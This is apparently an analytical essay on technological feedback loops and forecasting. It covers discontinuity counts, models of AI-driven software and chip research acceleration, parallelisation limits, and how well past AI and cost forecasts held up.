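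Twelve of the technologies, or 24 per cent, had a "big" possible discontinuity. Sempere guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of these as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, or 8 per cent of the technologies. Excluding printing, whose jump came in the fifteenth century, the big discontinuities arrived an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. From this average, Sempere estimated that a technology that has a jump at some point has about a 1 per cent chance of it each year.

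*Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) gives a short reason for each verdict. Aluminium jumped because new processes made it cheap, and radar because several countries developed it quickly during the Second World War. Radios became much cheaper when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, a spillover from one technology to another. Sempere did not look for coupled loops, and the reasons given are mostly new processes, wars and one-way spillovers.

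The steam engine received a "maybe" for a medium-sized discontinuity, and the type of transistor that made Moore's law possible received a "maybe" for a big one. That transistor could have been a sudden jump in one respect and still have started the steady growth in transistor counts.

Sempere admits that an interest in discontinuities may have led to too many positive verdicts, and a comment on the post provides some evidence of this. AI Impacts had examined eight of the fifty technologies. Sempere rated seven of those eight as plausibly having big discontinuities, but AI Impacts found discontinuities in only three.

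Another problem is that some categories are much broader than others. "Robotics" covers many more inventions than "condoms", so it has more chances to include a jump. Sempere found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of each of the two groups, broad and narrow. Medium-sized ones appeared in 29 per cent of the broad categories and 10 per cent of the narrow ones, so breadth may matter somewhat.

The choice of measure can make an even larger difference. In an earlier study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere measured ships by length and found that the *Great Eastern* was about 40 years ahead of its time, whereas AI Impacts found 400 years using tonnage and weight. In the same study, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 space flight was one year ahead of the trend in the time needed to travel around the world, but 27.5 years ahead of the trend in the logarithm of that time.

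One critic of the fifty-technology count doubts that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is useful, because with enough hindsight and variables a researcher can find a smooth curve behind almost any event. The critic prefers to ask whether a change was sudden for the people it affected, and gives the example of European ships reaching the Aztecs. By that standard, a feedback loop could be dangerous even if every measure of its progress rose smoothly.

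Other commenters disagreed about whether jumps in spending should count. When OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 in 2020, it used more computing power on a method whose gains it could already predict. One commenter argued that any jump from such a project would be in investment, not technology. This distinction is harder to apply to an economic feedback loop, in which better technology brings in the money for the next improvement.

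## What models of AI progress assume about these loops

The simplest forecasts of AI progress leave out feedback loops and extend existing trends. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, multiply three such trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in computing hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better software cuts the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together these trends raise *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for better software, about 11-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to ten.

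If the coupled loop were strong enough, this growth would become hyperbolic, though Genewein and colleagues call it "a strong assumption" that such growth would last. Nobody knows when limits would slow AI research, but several groups have tried to estimate how strong the loops are.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, produces better training data and gets more out of finished models. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the chip-equipment maker ASML, so that the same factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, including by mining the raw materials and building the factories.

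A loop accelerates if a number called r is above one. This number is how many times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. It is the inverse of the beta that measures diminishing returns in the model with two technologies, so a beta of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 5.

| Loop | Main lag | r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective compute |
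|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 1 | 50% | – | Trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% | Million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | Above 1 | 80% | 90% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

For software, Forethought starts from Epoch AI's estimates of how fast programs have become more efficient. These give an r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem solvers. The estimates measure only reductions in the computing power needed for the same task. AI research also gives models new abilities, which raises r, but a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. Weighing these effects, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate an r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The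 50 per cent reflects how far this range extends on both sides of one.

Forethought adjusted its figure for chip technology more times. Historical data suggest an r of about 5 for all the inputs to hardware research. If people's thinking makes up 60 per cent of those inputs, r falls to 3. Better chips can train cleverer AI researchers as well as run more of them, and Forethought guesses that the gain in cleverness might double r to 6. It then lowers r to 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and lower still because many experts believe that current chip technology is close to its limits. Without the doubling for cleverer researchers, r would be 2 instead of 4 before that last reduction.

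For chip production, the argument rests mostly on logic. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is at least one unless raw materials run short, and any improvement in the robots raises r.

All these probabilities apply only once AI has taken over the work in question, and they ignore regulation and conflict, so the 50 per cent is not the chance that a software explosion will happen. Forethought also expects the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent, since all three would be weak if extra intelligence added little to research. It allows for this in its combined figures. For example, it puts the chance that at least one of the software and chip technology loops would accelerate on its own at 75 per cent, but the chance would be 82.5 per cent if the two were independent.

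The order in which these loops start also matters. Forethought expects AI companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and they have all the data on how their own staff work. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes between specialists inside other companies, and testing a new idea may require a physical experiment. The software loop has a short lag, so it could repeat many times before the first improved chips arrived. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and slower growth driven by chips follows. In another, neither software nor chip technology is enough to speed up AI progress, which continues at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace until robots build factories fast enough to accelerate it.

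### How much automation would be enough

Davidson and colleagues put the loops into a single model and work out how much research AI would have to automate before growth became explosive. In the model, research effort combines human and AI labour. If AI does 20 per cent of the tasks in a field, doubling AI labour raises research effort by about 15 per cent (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), because people still do everything else.

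The amount of AI labour depends on how good the software is, how good the chips are and how many chips there are. With the number of chips fixed, the condition for explosive growth is

s/β₁ + h/β₂ > 1

where s is the automated share of software research and h the automated share of hardware research. The betas, which again measure diminishing returns, are about 1 for software (β₁) and 0.2 for hardware (β₂). The first term is the percentage by which software eventually improves when AI labour rises by one per cent, and the second is the same for hardware. Added together, they give the percentage by which AI labour rises in return, which is the loop strength.

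| What AI automates | Loop strength | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | h/0.2 = 5h | 20% |
| Software and hardware research equally | s/1 + s/0.2 = 6s | 17% |
| The same share of everything | About 7.5 times the share | 13% |

The last row adds the rest of the economy. General research has a beta of 3.1, so each doubling of general technology takes more than eight times as much effort as the last. General research therefore contributes only 1/3.1, or 0.32. Higher output also pays for more machinery, which raises the contribution to 0.48 if a third of national income goes to the owners of capital. Automating the production of goods and services adds another 1, because the extra output buys more chips. The total in this simplified version of the economy is 7.48, and 1/7.48 is 13 per cent, the figure Davidson and colleagues report.

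These shares are small because hardware accounts for most of the result. Without any automation of hardware research, software research would have to be 100 per cent automated to reach a loop strength of one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led just over 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Even if leading the work counts as automating it, that gives a strength of only 0.26, and AI would also have to automate 15 per cent of hardware research to reach one.

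Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to recent trends. In it, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields, and the growth formula reaches infinity within six years. The 5 per cent matters because full automation of software alone only puts the loop on the borderline, at 1. Automating 5 per cent of hardware research adds 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which takes it to 1.25. The simulation assumes that AI can already do all software research, so it does not forecast when that will happen.

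### What one more unit of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the software loop is strong enough now. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit higher than Opus 4.7.

Their loop has three links. The first runs from research effort to software efficiency, and they give it an elasticity of 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second runs from software efficiency to capability. Across models, a one per cent increase in training computation is associated with a rise of 0.065 units in the capability index, and they assume that a one per cent gain in efficiency adds the same amount. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 units. The third link runs from capability back to research effort. The loop strength exceeds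 one only if one more unit of capability raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than 15 per cent more productive.

Hardly anyone has measured that link, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is 9 per cent per unit (1.09^16 is about 4), which corresponds to a loop strength of a little under 0.6. For the gain to average 15 per cent per unit, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

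The fourfold gain is probably too high, because engineers reported it about their own work, and research also depends on experiments that a faster engineer can't always speed up. The 9 per cent figure may be too low for the current effect, because it is an average over the whole period and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had risen 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find them much more useful than before.

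The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. It rests on a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold yearly growth for the whole process of building a model. If research effort has still only tripled, the elasticity of efficiency with respect to effort is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But if research effort has also grown faster, as OpenAI's figure implies, the threshold moves back up. Better data on either growth rate could therefore change the conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain its own acceleration.

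METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

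A doubled pace is a large change, but it doesn't show whether the loop strength is above one, because a loop strength below one also speeds up progress while AI takes over more of the work. Outsiders can't examine the case in detail, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

The models above use past data to estimate how progress responds to more research effort. AI companies have roughly tripled their staff each year, whereas full automation could turn a few hundred researchers into the equivalent of millions. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell of Epoch AI doubts that the same relationship would hold for such a large increase. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds nothing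 if it makes the same discovery as the first.

Trammell gives the example of a factory whose robots build more robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. A training run consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any single run. Researchers also need to avoid repeating each other's work and to learn from each other's results.

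Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort is useful at any one time. Better tools, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once, raise the ceiling. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the ceiling makes no difference. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation increases the growth rate but can't keep increasing it.

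This weakens any argument that infers an explosion directly from historical data, though Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce one. AIs doing research can share their code, notes and memories, so they should be easier to coordinate than people. Progress can also come from better AI researchers rather than more of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes this in its model as better "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. Variety among AI researchers would also help. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, and current AI models are too alike.

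Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) allows for part of the problem. It cites estimates that software progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast if the workforce grew from hundreds to millions. These estimates are very speculative and describe the initial speed-up. Trammell's ceiling would matter more later, as the number of AI researchers kept growing.

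### Tasks that stay slow

In setting their thresholds, Davidson and colleagues assume that doubling AI labour always adds the same percentage to research effort. The economist Charles Jones has long argued that growth is limited by tasks that are essential but hard to improve. In his view, these bottlenecks would make the gain from each doubling shrink as AI became abundant. For example, if people have to do one hour of a ten-hour research project, AI can speed it up at most tenfold.

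Davidson and colleagues reply that the list of slow tasks isn't fixed. If AI learns to do half of the remaining hour's work, the maximum speed-up rises from ten to twenty. For growth to stay explosive in this example, people's share of the original work would have to halve for every doubling of research speed. That could happen if the remaining tasks are merely the ones AI hasn't learned yet, but it is much less likely if they involve waiting for a physical process or getting someone's permission.

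### The estimate for chips

In the model of software and chips, hardware supplies five of the six units of loop strength, so the thresholds depend heavily on hardware's beta of 0.2. If it were 0.5, the share of research that AI would have to automate would rise from 20 to 50 per cent for hardware alone, and from 17 to 33 per cent for software and hardware together. The value of 0.2 matches Bloom and colleagues' data on Moore's law, but those data come mainly from the decades before transistors began shrinking more slowly.

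Forethought accepts much of this criticism but still expects r to stay above one. It estimates that the current type of chip could improve about 100-fold before reaching its limits, and that other designs could eventually bring the total improvement to about a million-fold. These estimates show room for progress, but not that progress will be as easy as it used to be.

Forethought also reports interviews about chip design that can serve as a check. The interviewees thought an AI designer working at 100 times human speed might speed up hardware progress by a factor of two to four for a year. That is an elasticity of 0.15 to 0.30, which includes the required 0.2. So even if AI took over chip design completely, the hardware loop might only just accelerate, unless AI also sped up research on manufacturing.

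The effect so far seems to have been much smaller. The rough calculation for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip suggested that AI might provide 6 per cent of one generation's improvement, while the computation used to train leading models grew 25-fold. If training computation is a fair measure of AI labour, the elasticity is about 0.02, a tenth of what the loop would need.

Factories and laboratories slow the hardware loop even where they don't weaken it. So a model that treats every effect as immediate will give dates that are too early for any acceleration that relies on chips.

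Software research may depend on chips too. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. They also discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped most in the largest training runs. As an extreme illustration, they suppose that

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is software efficiency and T is training computation. With A and T both at 100, C is 10,000. Doubling A on its own changes nothing, while doubling both raises C to 40,000. If reality were anything like this, a software loop that ran on a fixed stock of chips would soon stall.

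Rising revenue could pay for the missing chips, though. Forethought tries to account for limits on experiments and estimates that r for software is between 0.5 and 2, so it could still be below or above one. A study of how well extra researchers can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

### Why forecasters disagree

In December 2025 Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term", according to the subtitle of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By November 2026, mainly because of AI's success in mathematics, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without these abilities. In mathematics people want to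 understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model. Patel thinks AI can make a lot of progress by combining known ideas and testing them persistently.

This in effect assumes that the software loop is strong and that most of the work in it is easy to check. The argument would fail if the important advances, unlike those in mathematics, required large, slow experiments.

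The AI Futures Project also relies mainly on software. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over research at a leading company and then improving itself rapidly. Its later model includes gains in research taste as well as in the number of AI researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that the doubled pace METR found puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation reaches full self-improvement in less than a year. This assumes that slow tasks and limits on parallel work will not become important, though Mowshowitz mentions that bottlenecks could still appear.

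Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, gives more weight to factors other than software. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. Metacast's transcript, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, includes a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. On this view, smarter AI is one of many inputs that have to advance together.

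Erdil's dates have since moved closer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil and Patel both now take a strong software loop seriously, but their forecasts are still a decade apart.

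In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and accept that it may automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They argue that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Estimates of loop strength can't capture how their view differs from the others.

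Cunningham and colleagues show how both sides could be partly right. They distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter to the economy. Only the narrow skills feed back into AI research, so the loop could accelerate while broad skills improved at their old pace or more slowly, for instance because data for them was scarce. The gap could also close suddenly. An AI that was good only at improving benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

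## Whether coupled loops make forecasts less reliable

There is little data on how strong AI's loops are, but researchers have tested forecasts for many other technologies, including some in coupled loops. Simple extrapolation did well in most of these tests. If a loop has run at a constant strength for years, its effect is already part of the trend, and a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing about the loop. Forecasts become less reliable when the loop's strength changes.

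### How well simple trends predict costs

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and beer. They chose a date in the past, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and extended it by up to 20 years. They repeated this for every possible starting date, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

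The errors grew in a regular way. If T is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the average, the mean squared error (on a logarithmic scale) is roughly proportional to

T + T²/m

The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time, and the second comes from misjudging the trend. With five yearly changes of data (m = 5), the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the sum, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. Using 16 yearly changes instead of five reduces the sum for ten years from 30 to about 16.

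These forecasts had no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, and over longer periods progress was slightly slower than forecast. If strengthening loops had often accelerated progress, the forecasts would have been too pessimistic. Basing the forecasts on more past data also reduced the errors about as much as it would if the trends never changed. The sample includes chips and hard disks, which computers need in order to be useful, and DNA sequencing, whose cost fell abruptly in 2008. Farmer and Lafond conclude that trends sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting impossible.

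The test makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is in one respect, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. A forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies to leave out.

They also found that technologies that improve faster are harder to predict. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10 per cent a year, and a typical year differed from that trend by 15 percentage points. Transistor costs fell at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, so a dollar bought about 1.65 times as many transistors each year. A typical year differed from that trend by 24 points. AI is also improving quickly, so forecasts of its progress should have wide margins of error even without a loop.

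A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), compared two ways of forecasting the costs of 51 products and technologies. One extrapolates the cost trend over time. The other uses *Wright's law*, which holds that each doubling of a product's total past output cuts its cost by a fixed percentage. The two methods did about equally well, because the total output of most products grows exponentially. If total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by 20 per cent every two years, and both methods give the same forecast.

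Under Wright's law, a product gets cheaper as more of it is made. A cheaper product also sells better, which raises output and completes an economic loop. Lafond and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their model, and their forecasts use the actual figures for future output. Their results therefore don't show how well anyone could have forecast the whole loop.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Statistical models did better than experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

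### How links between technologies can help

A forecaster who knows how technologies depend on each other can sometimes predict a change before it is visible in the overall trend. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the cost of building wind and solar power into its parts. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year since 1980. The other costs of a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. If this continues, these other costs will keep wind power from ever costing much less than $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines get. Extending the trend in the total cost would miss this limit.

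Both parts of the cost of solar power have fallen by about 12 per cent a year, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the total to reach about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050. But they calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow down. If costs depend on output, as in Wright's law, they would then fall more slowly, and solar power would cost $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

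Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tested the value of such links on a much larger scale. They used nearly 10 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, divided into about 650 fields. Citations between patents indicate how much each field draws on the others. In their model, a field's growth depends partly on its own research and partly on the growth of the fields it cites, weighted by how much it cites them.

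They fitted the model to data from 1947 to 2002 and used it to predict the number of patents in each field from 2003 to 2017. For comparison, they also made forecasts from each field's own history alone. Using the links between fields reduced the forecast error by an average of 20 percentage points, for example from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. The average reduction was 28 points when they also gave the model the other fields' actual growth rates for the forecast period.

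| Information about other fields | Average gain | Fields with better forecasts | Fields with significantly worse forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links and past growth | 20% | 63% | 18% |
| Links and actual future growth | 28% | 86% | 6% |

Only the first row describes a forecast that someone could have made in 2002. A gain of 20 per cent is still large, and it suggests that links between technologies often make forecasts more reliable. The gain doesn't prove that one field's progress caused another's. Fields that cite each other may grow together because the same customers want both. Such shared growth is useful to a forecaster but would mislead anyone trying to measure a feedback loop.

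*Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) studied 27 technologies that improved by between 3 and 65 per cent a year. Technologies tended to improve more slowly if changing one part often caused problems in others. The paper measured these interactions crudely, by how often patents used words such as "prevent" and "fail", but the measure might help to predict how fast a technology with little history will improve.

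### What patent counts cannot show

A technology can gain patents without getting cheaper or better, and Pichler and colleagues leave the connection between patents and costs to future research. They also used a fixed list of fields from a recent classification, so their test does not include the appearance of entirely new fields, where a forecaster would have the least history to extrapolate from.

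Citations are an imperfect measure of influence too. Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, point out that patents cite more prior work than they used to, that some applicants withhold citations for strategic reasons, and that patent examiners differ in how they work. The paper avoids some of these problems by comparing the wording of 6.5 million patent abstracts.

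Their results also show that when innovation in neighbouring fields rises unexpectedly, a field produces more patents of its own within about five years, but the effect then disappears. If the loop were strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, the effect would grow instead.

### How errors add up

Links between technologies can also make forecasts worse, because a mistake about one may come with a mistake about another. Suppose someone forecasts the supply of AI computing power by multiplying the growth in chips' price-performance by the growth in spending, and each forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, they sometimes cancel out, and the combined forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8 (1.41 times a single error on a logarithmic scale). If the errors are fully correlated, that factor rises to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5).

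A feedback loop between two technologies tends to correlate the errors in their forecasts. If chips turn out better than expected, AI products improve, revenue rises and companies spend more on chips, so the forecasts for both chips and AI are too low. The problem grows with the number of trends. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends to forecast effective compute. In such a forecast, three equal errors combine to 1.73 times a single error if they are independent and three times if they are fully correlated.

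Some feedback instead makes a trend easier to forecast. Chipmakers that followed the industry's shared timetable had a reason to spend more on research when they fell behind. Slower technical progress then came with higher spending, so errors in forecasting the two partly cancelled out.

A forecaster must also decide how much the makers of one technology learn from experience with others. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water, finds that different reasonable assumptions about these spillovers lead to very different cost forecasts, even with the same rate of learning. Suppose companies have built one unit of a new type and nine of an older type, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 20 per cent. They then build three more of the new type. If its makers learn only from their own output, which has doubled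 twice, from one to four, the cost falls by 36 per cent. If both types share the same experience, total output has risen only from 10 to 13, and the cost falls by 8 per cent.

### When a small difference in elasticity matters

The largest forecasting errors could come from a loop that is close to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in a technology's level increases its yearly progress by 1 + e per cent, including any help that comes back through other technologies. Growth is exponential if e is zero and hyperbolic if e is positive. Starting from a continuous growth rate g, the level after t years is

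(1 − e·g·t)^(−1/e)

times the starting level. This reaches infinity when e·g·t = 1. The table shows what happens if growth starts at 50 per cent a year.

| Total elasticity | Level after 2 years | Level after 5 years | When the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.3 | Never |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 12 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 18 | After 20 years |
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 102 | After 6.7 years |

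After two years, an elasticity of 1.1 puts the technology only about 6 per cent above a plain exponential, and an elasticity of 1.3 puts it about 21 per cent above. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide such differences. Transistor costs also improved at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, and with their usual variation, two years of random shocks could put the level 40 per cent above the trend or 29 per cent below. A forecaster might also explain the 6 per cent gap by assuming that growth had been a steady 53 per cent a year. Two people could therefore accept the same recent data and make completely different forecasts for the next ten years.

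Pichler and colleagues estimate that the total elasticity across patent fields is between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on whether they measure growth over one, five or ten years. This is below one, so innovation would slow if research effort stopped growing. If research effort grows at the same rate in every field, long-run growth in their model is proportional to 1/(1 − elasticity), which is 6.7 for an elasticity of 0.85 and 16.7 for 0.94. The same growth in research effort would therefore support 2.5 times as much growth in innovation at the upper estimate as at the lower one. The uncertainty is even greater for AI, because estimates for the software loop lie on both sides of one.

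### How recent AI forecasts have fared

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the topics and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and a mathematics contest, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent.

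Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions, the typical individual forecaster did no better than a program that extended the current trend, partly because many of the quantities changed slowly.

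Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected AI to progress very quickly. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the best scores AI systems achieved.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
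| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents also underestimated revenue by almost half. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did.

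The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the project's own scenario, *AI 2027*. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, but AI's contribution to research was behind. By August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

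Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, scores ten predictions she made in January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. By August, AI was reaching these milestones roughly 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead of schedule in mathematics and about on schedule in making videos and organizing events, though it still couldn't plan a wedding by itself. Cotra warns that tasks that are easy to specify, and so easy to make predictions about, also tend to be easier for AI.

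The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

### Loops, investment or poor measures?

Feedback loops can explain little of what forecasters missed between 2022 and 2025. The AI Futures Project cites a randomized trial by METR in which open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Larger investment in chips, such as the surge of 2023, is a more likely cause. Some of that money may have come through an economic loop, since successful AI products attract investors, but AI was not yet doing much of the research.

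The errors in the 2025 survey don't look like the result of a feedback loop either. A general acceleration should have raised most scores above the forecasts, but respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, underestimated them on Cybench and were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend on Cybench, and others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores for hacking, which may be a simpler explanation for the low forecasts.

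Almost half of the error about revenue may have come from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the companies' annualized revenue, but by the end of 2024 it was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold. Demand grew much faster than expected, but that alone is weak evidence about how much AI was speeding up research.

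Poor measures also affect forecasts of AI's abilities. A common measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says its author had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tests, but they now seem to be about 20 times as long. A forecast based on one set of tasks can therefore be accurate for those tasks and badly wrong about similar ones.

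The AI Futures Project had a related problem with *AI 2027*. It judged AI's contribution to research to be behind schedule mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which the forecast had set too high.

Combining several benchmarks avoids some of these difficulties. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from different tests on a common scale and finds that extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. A strengthening loop could cause such an error, but so could faster growth in computing power.

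Separating these causes requires data on both computing power and ability, and few AI systems have public data on both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public records of 62 systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. Costa found no estimates of training computation for the closed systems released in 2026. If such a system does better than expected, outsiders can't tell whether the company used better methods or more chips.

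The case for a loop is stronger in 2026. METR tentatively attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, and some of Cotra's milestones may have arrived early for the same reason. But estimates of that help vary widely. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites both another METR study, in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's employees. METR considers its own figure too low. One of the update's authors settles on a factor of two.

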